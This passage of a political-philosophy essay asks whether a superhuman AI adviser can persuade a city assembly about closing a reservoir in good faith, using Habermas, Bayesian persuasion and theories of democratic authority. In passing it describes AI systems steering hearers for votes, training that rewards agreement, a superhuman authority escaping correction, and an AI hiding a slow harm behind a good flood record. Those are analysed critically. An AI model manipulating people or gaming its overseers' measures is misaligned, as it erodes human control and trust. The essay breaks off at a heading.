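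This kind of questioning can remove bad arguments from the assembly's debate about the reservoir and still leave good ones on both sides. The members could use a checker to test the inference from their premises to closure, and audit every definition in it. But they would have to decide for themselves whether they believed one of the premises, that keeping eleven farms does not justify a certain yearly risk of flooding.

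## Good faith and the choice of what to say

Even if a program confirmed every inference in the adviser's case, the adviser would still have chosen which case to make. Most of what the members hear will also reach them without any such check, as an explanation from someone who knows more than they do. Teachers and doctors give explanations like this every day, and few people would call it manipulation. Someone who thinks that a superhuman speaker can do the same might argue as follows:

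1. Whether a speaker acts communicatively or strategically depends on the speaker's orientation, whatever the gap in ability.
2. A speaker who states the reasons it really holds, wants hearers to judge them on their merits and accepts refusal is oriented towards understanding.
3. A speaker can have this orientation towards hearers who reason far less well.
4. Good-faith explanation is therefore communicative action, however large the gap.

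Premise 1 follows from Habermas's definitions, and a case from medicine supports it. Menezes (2026), in *Communicative Rationality and Clinical Decision‐Making*, describes a patient with an irregular heartbeat whose doctor quickly goes through the risks and benefits of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The patient nods, and the doctor records that he agreed. His fear of bleeding, or of taking a drug for the rest of his life, never comes up. Menezes calls this "persuasion disguised as education", because the doctor's aim was to get him to take the drug. A second doctor with the same training could say many of the same sentences but stop to find out what worried him. The gap in knowledge would be the same, and only the doctor's aim would differ.

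Ordinary consultations also support premise 3. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on how doctors and patients talk, describes patients who stop the doctor to ask "What is a palpitation?" and doctors who rephrase a technical term without being asked. In interviews for *Health Literacy as Communicative Action*, people at risk of illness contrasted "communication at eye-level" with consultations where they felt the doctor was pushing them towards one option. They may not have noticed when doctors pushed them more skilfully.

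The argument is strongest when it requires only that the adviser honestly offer the members reasons. A defender need not claim that the adviser and the members argue as equals, or even that the members will understand. This seems right for teachers and doctors. A teacher who explains long division doesn't have to reopen the question of whether it works, and Blake (1995), in *Ideal Speech Conditions, Modern Discourse and Education*, points out that teaching can be free of manipulation without being discourse at all.

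But teachers and doctors cannot foresee exactly which sentence will win agreement. Habermas relied on something like this in a 1988 essay, writing that illocutionary goals are "not, unlike causally produced effects, at the disposal of the individual participant". The adviser, by contrast, knows that opening with the mine maps will win forty-one votes and opening with the farms only twenty-six, five short of a majority. Both presentations are true and contain only reasons that the adviser holds, so the adviser decides the result by choosing which one to give.

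A common way of defining honest persuasion does not address this problem. The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas proposed in 2024 that one person rationally persuades another if she changes his attitude only by giving him reasons, he changes it because he recognises some of them, and she intends all this. An adviser that picked the maps to win the fifteen extra votes would satisfy this definition.

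Predicting that listeners will accept an argument does no harm in itself. A teacher who shows a class Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can be almost certain that the class will accept it, but any class would accept any clear version of the proof. The adviser's foresight matters because different honest presentations lead to different votes. This can easily happen when a decision depends on considerations that point both ways, as it does here, where the danger from the dam and the ruin of the farms are both real.

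### The prosecutor and the judge

The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that being rational does not make hearers immune to this kind of selection. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants only to get the verdict right. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance of guilt, and the judge will convict if the evidence raises that to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. He must then report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

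With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of a hundred defendants, the test incriminates all thirty who are guilty and thirty of the seventy who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she therefore puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or exactly 50%, and convicts.

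| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible, yet she convicts 60% of them without making any mistake in her reasoning. Rational updating requires only that her possible estimates of the probability of guilt average out to her initial 30%, and they do, since she ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. The prosecutor exploits the fact that she convicts once her estimate reaches 50%. Evidence that lowers it from 30% to zero does him no harm, because she would have acquitted anyway, and it allows him to raise her estimate to 50% as often as possible in other cases. Only he benefits,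 since the judge reaches the correct verdict in 70% of cases, the same share as with no investigation.

A stricter judge would limit the prosecutor but not stop him. If she convicted only at 90%, his best test would incriminate the thirty guilty defendants and about three innocent ones. Robertson finds that a prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. He also has to know how likely she thinks guilt is before she sees the test result. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) is about an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know this. If he used the three-in-seven test on a judge who began at 20%, an incriminating result would raise her only to about 37%, and she would never convict. Ordinary persuaders often make mistakes like this, which protects their hearers, but a speaker that predicted its hearers accurately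 would seldom make them.

Real people behave roughly as the model predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that lone persuaders chose noisy tests and that the people they advised followed the results.

The prosecutor fits awkwardly into Habermas's scheme. He gives the judge only evidence and doesn't deceive her, whereas the strategic actor in a passage from Habermas quoted in *A heuristic model for collaborative practice* uses threats or rewards. Filipiak, in *Strategic actions according to Jürgen Habermas*, notes that Habermas concentrated on concealed strategic action when he argued that strategic speech is parasitic. Filipiak also examines the status of open strategic action. The prosecutor is acting strategically in the open, since he chose the test for the verdicts it would produce. True statements, full openness and a perfectly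 rational hearer are therefore not enough to make an exchange communicative.

### Supplying the story

The prosecutor controls what evidence exists, but a persuader can also steer people who already have all the evidence by telling them what it means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer no new data, only a "model", an account of how past events bear on the future. In the theory, hearers can judge how well a proposed model fits the facts but do not come up with models of their own.

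Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing these results, an investor considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the rate was the same for all five companies and stays the same for the sixth, she should put the sixth company's chance of success at 57%. A persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, her estimate should be 80%.

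Suppose the simple account is true. Under that account, this sequence of results has a probability of only 1.7%, because a mixed run is unlikely at any single success rate, compared with 8.3% under the persuader's account. An investor who picks the account that makes the facts most probable will therefore pick the false one. She overlooks that the persuader saw the results before deciding where to divide them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam observe that even social scientists find it hard to correct for this sort of freedom.

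Such persuaders can't make people believe just anything. They can't convincingly present one successful free throw as proof that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because that would require successful free throws to be extremely rare, and everyone knows they aren't. The better an account fits what hearers already believe, the less it can change their minds. But more data may help the persuader, because a longer history can be divided in more places.

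The adviser can therefore hand over all forty years of pressure readings and still guide what the members conclude from them. It might tell them that only the readings since the old mine flooded matter, which may well be true. The members can see that this account fits the record, but not how many other accounts the adviser considered. They may also fare worse than the judge, who was no less accurate on average with the prosecutor's investigation than without it. They could be like the investor, who would have done better if the persuader had never spoken to her.

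### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

A good-faith adviser can reply that it isn't like the prosecutor, because it merely knows how the vote will go. People do foresee effects they don't intend. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but if the anaesthetic worked unusually well, she wouldn't look for another way to cause pain. As the philosopher Michael Bratman argued, intended effects, unlike merely foreseen ones, guide what a person does next.

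This gives us a way to tell the two kinds of adviser apart. Suppose the adviser plans to open with the mine maps because the danger starts in the mine, and foresees forty-one votes. Overnight a few members change their minds, and it now foresees that this opening will lose. It was aiming at the majority if it rearranges the presentation to win it back, but not if it opens with the maps anyway. Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, was plainly aiming at the outcome. According to *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), it finished first in an eight-game tournament against 21 people, partly because it predicted what the others intended and wrote its messages accordingly.

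An AI system's words can also reflect an aim that appears nowhere in its deliberation. If a developer rewards a system whenever users agree with it, training will favour whatever sentences produce agreement. The system may later offer reasons that it holds, without planning to win agreement, and still offer those particular reasons because similar ones won people over in training. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion without requiring intent. They mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend it to convince anyone of this. For an AI adviser, we therefore need to ask whether the system or its training would have changed the presentation if it had failed to win agreement.

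Trying to win votes is not always objectionable. *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit* (Plot 2009) criticises Habermas for reducing perlocutionary speech to manipulation, and argues that the strategic and communicative sides of politics are intertwined. A councillor who campaigns for closure wants to win, but she can still fit Habermas's 1986 definition if she wants members to vote for closure because they accept her reasons. Unfortunately, an adviser that wants the same thing and picks whichever reasons the members will accept also seems to fit it. Only the phrase "without reservation" could exclude such an adviser, if it means holding back nothing that would change the hearers' minds. But an adviser with ten thousand relevant considerations and one evening must leave most of them out, and some of those would change votes.

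The adviser cannot avoid the problem by refusing to choose, because it has to begin with something, and it can foresee the result of saying nothing too. It can choose on grounds other than the result, for instance by taking the largest sources of risk first. But it can also foresee how each such rule would turn out, and might favour "largest risk first" because that rule leads to the result it wants. Committing to the rule early would not prevent this, since the prosecutor also commits to his test before he knows the result. It would help more if the assembly chose the rule. The members could require every adviser to set out a proposal's costs before its benefits, or draw lots for the order. The adviser would still know how the vote would go, but it would no longer choose the order.

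### What to ask of the speaker

The adviser chooses more than the order of topics, and the members cannot make all of these choices themselves. They need conditions that the adviser should meet when making the rest.

An adviser should state only reasons it holds. It shouldn't tell the farmers that their soil is exhausted if it doesn't believe so. It would also be dishonest, though less obviously, to offer a true fact as its reason when something else convinced it. Suppose the groundwater analysis convinced the adviser, but it talks instead about a crack in the spillway, which is real but which it considers trivial. If the surveyor shows that the crack is harmless, the adviser won't change its mind, and she will have wasted her objection. The models that reasoned about moral dilemmas with one kind of argument and answered with another may have put their questioners in this position. The adviser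 could still mention the crack honestly if it added that the crack hadn't convinced it.

Arguing in good faith can lose votes. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when persuaders compete, one who wants the hearer to reach the right conclusion may do best with a false explanation that leads there and fits past data more closely than the true one. A good-faith adviser cannot use that explanation.

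Taken literally, the condition would also forbid harmless simplification. Doctors tell patients that anticoagulants thin the blood, although they don't. A patient who wants to know whether he will bleed more easily loses nothing by hearing this. Such a simplification is honest if the missing detail would not change his decision and the doctor supplies it when he asks. Exact language is not always safer. *The TouCAN Codebook* notes that some medical terms mean something different in everyday speech, and a patient may well think that a "positive" test result is good news. With a superhuman speaker, however, hearers have to rely on the speaker's judgement about which details would have mattered to them.

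None of this deals with how the adviser selects among the reasons it does hold. Making it disclose how it selected them would expose a hidden filter, such as a habit of mentioning only the worst readings. But the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chose his test and still convicts sixty people. She can give the result its proper weight, but she lacks the evidence he decided not to collect. Disclosure also helps only people who can work out what is missing. A woman buying a used car can take the seller's silence about its mileage as a bad sign because she knows that every car has one. If the adviser never mentions the mine, the members may not know there is anything to ask about.

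The adviser could be required to volunteer the best objections to its own case. It would then have to present the ruin of the farms as forcefully as the danger from the dam, just as the prosecutor would have to order the test that clears all the innocent. An insincere speaker could technically comply by raising objections that sound serious but that it can easily answer. So "best" has to mean the objections most likely to change the members' minds if they fully understood them, and the adviser may be the only one who knows which those are.

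Letting the hearers set the questions gives the speaker less control over what is discussed. Menezes's patient might have refused the drug, or accepted it with fewer fears, if the doctor had begun by asking what he wanted to know. The farmers would certainly ask about compensation, whatever the adviser had planned to discuss. But they can ask only what occurs to them, and the adviser may have foreseen every question. This condition works better with the previous one, because the adviser can raise what the members wouldn't think to ask, and they can pursue what it would have preferred to skip.

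A speaker who accepts refusal can't threaten the hearer or treat a no as a symptom of panic. The speaker should still be allowed a second attempt, just as a teacher may try another explanation when the first one fails. But an adviser with a thousand sound arguments and endless patience could accept a refusal every evening and come back the next day with another argument until one works. Hearers therefore need to be able to end the discussion as well as say no. Even this gives little protection against an adviser that can predict, before it starts, that the hearer will say yes, because it will never face a refusal.

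### Whether the influence survives being explained

The last condition on the list is a publicity test, which an influence passes if it would still work once the speaker explained it. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics, holding that a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. Habermas used the idea to separate innocent effects from hidden strategy. In his 1988 essay, a speaker asks someone to give money to a third person. The gift may please the recipient's wife, and the speaker could say so beforehand without spoiling the effect. But if he wants the money to fund preparations for a burglary, and knows that the hearer would disapprove, his request works only as long as he keeps that purpose secret.

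The test works well on the adviser's opening. If it told the members, "I began with the maps because that order wins fifteen more votes," and some of them then withdrew their support, the order would have won support that the reasons could not. The persuader with the entrepreneur's history would also have difficulty passing the test. His account impresses the investor partly because she doesn't consider how freely he chose it. It would impress her less if he told her that he had tried every way of dividing the results and picked the most flattering. General suspicion is not a substitute for such an explanation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold when hearers are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

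The timing of the speaker's explanation also matters. A teacher who leads a pupil to a proof through questions would ruin the exercise by announcing the answer first, but if she explains her method afterwards, the pupil still sees why the proof works. A fairer test is therefore whether the hearer would remain convinced after learning the method, rather than whether the method would have worked had the speaker explained it beforehand.

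Publicity can also mean giving everyone the same explanation. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a persuader can sometimes win over two people by giving them different accounts in private when no single public account would persuade both. If the adviser tells the farmers one story about the readings and the city's residents another, each group may find its own convincing. Making all the answers public would at least let the groups compare them.

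The prosecutor passes the publicity test, though, because he has already explained everything to the judge and still influences her. She can reasonably complain that he avoided a better available test because it would have shown her who was guilty, which is what she wanted to know. Her complaint gives some reason to think he does something wrong, even though prosecutors are supposed to seek convictions.

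This suggests a stricter condition, that the speaker should choose what to say as the hearers would want if they knew the alternatives, given what they are trying to find out. The judge would choose the fully revealing test, which would make her right every time instead of 70 times in 100. The prosecutor fails this condition, and so does an adviser that picks its opening to win votes. A doctor who says that a drug thins the blood meets it, because most patients would rather hear that than an explanation of clotting factors. The condition also solves the problem of the ten thousand considerations, since hearers with one evening to spare would want the speaker to leave most of them out.

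The weakness of this condition is that hearers usually cannot check whether the speaker has complied. They don't know the alternatives, and if they could survey them all, they would hardly need the adviser. They can ask someone else for the same brief, examine how the developer trained the system, or check whether a random sample of the omitted considerations would have mattered. But the condition mostly defines good faith without providing a way to recognise it.

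### Competing speakers

Courts let the defence answer the prosecutor rather than relying on his good faith. Suppose the defence can order a perfect test for the sixty defendants whom the prosecutor's test incriminates. The judge then acquits the thirty who are innocent and convicts the rest, as she would have done after a fully revealing investigation.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), however, show in *Competition in Persuasion* that the effect of competition on how much information comes out is "ambiguous in general". They identify the condition under which competing speakers are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. Roughly, whatever the others reveal, each speaker must be able to produce alone any more informative result that all of them could have produced together. A defence lawyer meets this condition if able to order any test the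 prosecutor could order, but not if limited to calling character witnesses.

*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses speakers who compete for one person's business by revealing how good their own proposals are. Each speaker reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing persuaders who spoke in turn together revealed more than a single persuader did.

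In the reservoir case, the city's engineers therefore cannot do the job of the defence, because they can't find everything the adviser could have found. A second superhuman adviser might do it if it favoured a different result or gained by exposing the first one's omissions, as in the debates between AI systems. Two advisers that both favoured closure would have no reason to correct each other.

Even well-matched rivals can make things worse if they compete over what the evidence means. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, each persuader has to offer an account that fits the past so well that no rival account can beat it. But an account that makes the past look unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds. Members who began by thinking the dam was sound could hear two brilliant advisers explain away every alarming reading and still believe it was sound. Competition therefore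 seems more useful when rivals can add evidence than when they can only reinterpret what everyone has already seen.

### An adviser with no stake in the vote

Another reply is that the prosecutor steers because he wants convictions, so an adviser with no preference about the vote would have no motive to steer. This removes the crudest danger, but indifference is neither necessary nor sufficient for good faith. A doctor may care very much whether her patient stops smoking and still tell him everything relevant. An adviser that cares about nothing might not bother to mention the objections.

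A better proposal is that the adviser should care only that the members judge correctly, but this still gives it the same reason to steer them that the prosecutor has. If the adviser already knows that the dam will fail, judging correctly about the dam means believing that it will fail. An adviser that picks the presentation most likely to produce a correct belief will therefore pick the one most likely to produce that belief.

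The adviser would have to want the members to be able to tell whether it is right. It should then prefer an explanation that would convince them if the dam were unsafe but not if it were sound. A moving account of a drowned valley might win forty-one votes whether or not the dam is safe. An invitation to choose any ten gauges, read them and compare the results with a published safe limit might win only thirty-three, but it would have won almost none if the pressure had been normal. The members' agreement would then depend on the condition of the dam rather than on the adviser's skill.

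An adviser with this aim can use its ability to predict its hearers to foresee how they would respond to each explanation in either case, and choose the one for which their responses would differ most. The adviser is then selecting its words for their effect, but the effect is that the members can judge for themselves, which is what a speaker oriented towards understanding wants anyway. So premise 2 can still hold, provided that wanting reasons judged on their merits includes choosing reasons that give the hearers a real chance of catching a mistake. The proposal is harder to apply to whether the city should accept the risk to keep the farms, because there are no gauges to read. There the adviser can present the considerations on both sides as strongly as it can, in an order the members have chosen.

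An adviser that does all this may still lose the vote. Suppose the adviser is right that the dam will fail, but the explanation that best lets the members judge would win only twenty-six votes, while a description of the drowned valley would win forty-one. Many people would forgive the adviser for describing the valley, as they would forgive someone who lied to get a crowd out of a burning building. But it would have acted strategically, and it could not afterwards claim that its reasons for closing the reservoir had convinced the assembly.

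## From agreement to legitimate authority

Suppose the adviser meets every condition of good faith and still wins. Forty-one of the sixty members vote to close the reservoir, and each can say why. Nobody from the eleven farms sits in the assembly, and several of the farmers think the dam is sound. In the spring an official will shut off their water, and if they cut the padlock, the police will come. The members may have reached an understanding with the adviser, or at least with one another, but the farmers haven't agreed to anything, and they can fairly ask what gives the assembly the right to ruin them.

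Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes two things the city might claim: legitimacy, which means that it may issue and enforce the order because of the process that produced it, and authority, which means that the order gives the farmers a duty to obey. The police might be entitled to clear the valley even if a farmer who hid in her barn did nothing wrong. Habermas wanted both, a law that the state may enforce and that people can also obey out of respect for it.

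### What everyone affected could accept

Habermas's discourse principle, as stated in *Between Facts and Norms*, holds that a rule about how to act is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it "as participants in rational discourse". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first applied the principle to morality and later extended it to law, with a further principle for each. A moral norm is valid if everyone could freely accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. A law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process that is itself established by law. When citizens argue about laws, they can also appeal to what works and to the kind of community they want to live in, and they can settle for a fair compromise.

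Much depends on the word "could". Suppose the adviser uses its skill at predicting people to work out what the farmers and residents would agree to after a year of ideal discussion, and announces the result. Everyone could agree to the rule, so it seems valid although nobody has discussed it. Habermas tried to prevent this by insisting that people must test norms in real argument with one another, and he criticised Kant for a moral test that one person can carry out alone. But his advocatory discourse lets participants speak for absent people, and critics doubt that he can then maintain the difference between real argument and a test carried out alone. If two people may stand in for a million, a system that simulates the million accurately might seem to do better.

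Habermas has a better answer for laws, because his principle of democracy requires a process that actually takes place. He wanted citizens to be able to see themselves as having made the laws they live under, and predicting their consent does not give them that role. For the same reason, being correct does not make an order legitimate. A correct order from a perfectly informed adviser would only be good advice, whereas a mistaken law from an open democratic process could still be legitimate, provided it did not contradict basic moral principles. The results of the process are only presumed to be reasonable, and citizens can reopen them.

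### Public opinion and formal decisions

No city can put every question to everyone, so Habermas described democracy as running on two tracks. Parliaments, courts and the agencies around them make binding decisions. Outside these bodies is an informal public, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as including religious groups, political associations, campaigners and the media. Nobody organises this wider discussion, and it doesn't have to end in a decision. When people who are free to object come to share a view there, they create what Habermas calls communicative power. Institutional "sluices" let this power into the formal bodies, which refine it and turn it into law.

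In the reservoir case, a farmers' union might hold a meeting about the closure, and a newspaper might print the union's figures for lost harvests. A member of the assembly reads them and proposes an amendment to pay for new wells. Habermas thought influence should flow in this direction, from the public to the assembly. If the administration instead decides on closure and then induces the public to comply, this reverses the flow, and he regarded the result as neither legitimate nor stable. An adviser could cause this reversal without any official intending it. If it talks privately with thousands of residents before the vote and also briefs the assembly, it shapes both the decision and the public opinion that ought to check that decision.

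Critics doubt that public argument turns into official power even without such an adviser. William Scheuerman complained that Habermas never showed where in government this happens. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that public reasons steer political decisions at all. If Luhmann is right, an adviser that took over policy would take control from administrators, since the public never had it. Still, on Habermas's account the farmers have a precise complaint if nothing they said in public could have changed the outcome.

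### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls similarly held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who exercise it owe citizens reasons they can follow. Rost observes that Rawls tests the content of a justification, whereas Habermas tests the process that produced the law. An adviser that issued a decree with a short, clear explanation might satisfy Rawls's demand for accessible reasons, but it would fail Habermas's test because no citizen had taken part. If an assembly debated for a month and then closed the reservoir because of a reasoning step no human can follow, it would have gone through a process but could not give the farmers a reason they could assess.

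A reason that relies on hydrology can be accessible to citizens even if not all of them have mastered the subject. Rawls allowed public arguments to draw on the conclusions of science where these are not controversial, but that allowance does not cover reasoning that no scientist can follow.

Habermas's view of religious arguments suggests how he might have treated such reasoning. Rawls expected believers to translate their religious reasons into terms that non-believers could accept, which Habermas thought placed too much of the burden on believers. He let citizens offer any reasons they liked in informal debate, but required lawmaking bodies to justify coercive laws with reasons that all can accept. By the same rule, a newspaper columnist could cite the adviser's ninth step to argue for closure, but the assembly would need a reason of the second kind, such as the adviser's record with forty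 other dams, which a sceptical farmer can check.

### The case for obeying without understanding

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people can have good reason to obey an authority whose reasoning they do not follow. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate if its directives help people act on reasons they already have.

Suppose a farmer must decide a hundred times whether to move her cattle off the flood plain, and gets it right 60 times. The river authority would get it right 90 times. She wants her cattle to live, so she has reason to do what it tells her. She gains nothing if she obeys only when she already agrees, because she would make the same hundred choices as before. To benefit, she has to let the authority's directives replace her own judgement about the river, at least where she cannot tell which of them are mistaken. Raz made an exception for matters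 where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry.

She also needs a way to tell that the authority is better than she is. Daniel Viehoff points out in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's directives lose their value if reliably working out what they require is no easier for people than assessing the reasons on their own. He adds that in a society with many outlooks, citizens normally have either no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or reasons to obey different ones. A single adviser far better than every human expert might end the disagreement over whom to obey, but only if people could tell that it was better.

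A simpler argument appeals to results. If institutions are legitimate because they produce just outcomes, whoever produces the most just outcomes should decide. Rost considers this the strongest case for giving AI systems a part in government. It also avoids several familiar defences of democracy, which rest on doubts about experts. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by the wise partly because no identifiable group had shown the necessary competence. Peter observes in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which robust enough expertise is not available. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups reason better together than individual experts do. A superhuman adviser might have the expertise that Dahl and Peter found missing, and Landemore's argument may not apply to it because she was writing about human experts.

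### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that they should therefore rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that the expert may be correct but asks, "what makes you boss?"

He thought the question could have a good answer. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he argued that some premise must connect expertise with authority. He proposed that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable. The claim need not satisfy people who are crazy, but if reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates make better decisions, their having made a decision does not justify imposing it on everyone.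 In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he agreed with Caplan that majorities boss people too.

Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that someone who can accurately say "because I know best" has a more satisfactory answer than someone who can accurately say "because there are more of us", and that general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. He is right that a majority needs a justification as much as an expert does. But his comparison relies heavily on the word "accurately". If a farmer cannot tell whether the adviser knows best, its greater knowledge gives her no reason she can use. She can, however, watch the votes being counted and cast her own at the next election.

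Estlund's objection is weaker against a very good adviser. If the adviser had been right about every dam for thirty years, perhaps no reasonable citizen would doubt its expertise on dams, so its claim to that expertise would be generally acceptable. But few people would so readily accept it as an expert on how much flood risk justifies ruining a farm.

### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who has debated with Habermas for decades, argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against institutions that bypass public argument by expecting citizens to defer blindly. Because critics took "blindly" in several ways, Lafont distinguishes three senses in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020). Deference is informationally blind when a person knows nothing about the subject, reflectively blind when she has no reason at all to defer to this particular agent, and politically blind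 when she has no reason to expect the agent's decisions to match those she would make herself, given her own values and the relevant information.

Lafont's objection to political blindness doesn't apply to Raz's farmer as long as she and the river authority both want the cattle to live. It may apply to the farmers at the reservoir, because an adviser that reliably reaches correct decisions might give their way of life less weight than they do.

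Goodin, in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that people can avoid deferring blindly by using their own judgement about whom to defer to, when, and how far. He also raises the possibility that citizens who value correctness above everything else could adopt a decision as their own simply because it is probably correct. Lafont thinks this is impossible. Suppose people accept, on someone else's word, that editing the genes of human embryos is permissible. It might be permissible because it is harmless, or because the benefits outweigh the risks, and each reason would require them to revise different beliefs. Without knowing the reason, they cannot fit the verdict in with their other beliefs. "You may blindly obey decisions," she writes, "but you cannot blindly make them your own." She also thinks a right to withdraw consent does not solve the problem, since citizens who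 authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they can change their minds later.

She also argues from coercion. In science, people may ignore views that others refuted long ago, but in politics they owe a justification to everyone they are going to force, including those they think are wrong. A mother who forbids her son to text while driving should answer his actual objections, so that he can come to accept the rule himself. If she forbids him to eat a vegan diet, answering his objections may show her that he has the better argument. The assembly likewise owes the farmers a reply to what they have said about the dam, even if the adviser is sure they are mistaken.

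The argument from coercion seems the stronger of the two when the adviser is superhuman. Lafont's test for political blindness is only whether a person has reason to expect decisions that fit her values. An adviser that knew each citizen's values in detail might pass this test better than any elected representative, at least on questions where citizens agree. Lafont would not call this self-government, because she also wants citizens to have effective and continuing opportunities to control decisions. An adviser that always gave people what they would have chosen could still leave them without that control.

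### Central banks and courts

A defender of the adviser can reply that people already obey institutions they don't understand. Central banks set interest rates that affect whether families can afford their homes, and most of those families could not explain the models behind the decision. Courts strike down popular laws for reasons that few voters read.

In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) accepts that experts may make such decisions if citizens have first set the goals, such as how much priority to give to preventing unemployment and inflation. In a pandemic, she writes, doctors and economists can describe the choices, but citizens must decide which economic risks are worth taking to save lives. *The expertocratic shortcut*, by René Gabriëls, describes a danger he thinks Lafont overlooks, that of scientific experts who expect politicians to defer blindly and accept the agenda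 the experts set. An assembly that always did what its adviser recommended would fit this description, even if it voted each time.

Rost explains why deference to central banks is tolerable. The banks publish minutes, and their officials testify before legislatures. Legislators have their own economists, can see whether inflation is on target, and can replace the bank's leaders. A family that does not understand interest rates therefore relies on other people who understand them well enough to object. Courts are more contentious. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of Lafont's book, raises the question of whether they are a shortcut too. Lafont defends judicial review because it gives a citizen the right to make the majority answer her claim that a law violates her rights.

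These examples show that not every citizen has to understand every decision. But they do not support the authority of an adviser that nobody can assess, because an independent central bank is still watched by people who can tell, at least roughly, when it has failed.

### Six tests for a superhuman authority

Rost generalises this point, arguing that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rawls needs it because citizens must follow the justifications they receive, and Raz needs it because they must be able to judge an authority's record. Nobody had reason to state the assumption while all rulers were human.

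To see what happens without it, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with constitutional authority over one area, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. Other institutions keep all their remaining powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve the system and must renew its mandate at intervals. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He tries each of six tests on an existing institution, then applies them to this arrangement.

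| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can anyone justify its power to the people under it? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
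| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

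In 458 BC, during a crisis, the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator, with full powers for up to six months. He ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to step down and could have punished him for refusing. People might be unable to punish a superhuman system. It would then be corrigible only if it valued accepting correction or if engineers had built constraints it could not get around. Nobody has demonstrated such constraints for a system that capable.

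Non-domination fails even if the adviser is kind, because Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not it is used. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, but here the power comes from the difference in ability, which no reform removes. Subsidiarity can fail without anyone seizing power. If the adviser runs the reservoir well, the assembly may put it in charge of the drains next year and the roads the year after, each time by a proper vote. This could happen faster in an emergency, or if the adviser found that drains and roads affect each other.

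The most original point in the analysis is that the tests fail together. A central bank that explains its decisions poorly still has to face a committee, and the government can still replace its governor, so one weakness does not destroy its legitimacy. A superhuman authority's overseers would have trouble following its justifications, judging its performance and contesting its decisions, all because it reasons far better than they do.

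The argument from results then runs into a regress. To know that the adviser produces good outcomes, people must evaluate them independently, which requires good measures. But judging whether a measure captures what they care about may require the ability that only the adviser has. Suppose the city judges the adviser by the number of floods. The adviser might reduce floods by storing water underground, where it slowly dissolves something that will poison the wells in forty years. The members would see an excellent record, and only the adviser would know about the poison.

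The regress is serious for hidden or slow harms. It matters less for a dry tap or a burst dam, which people can recognise without knowing the cause. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, and having several systems check one another.

### Illegitimate, or beyond existing theory

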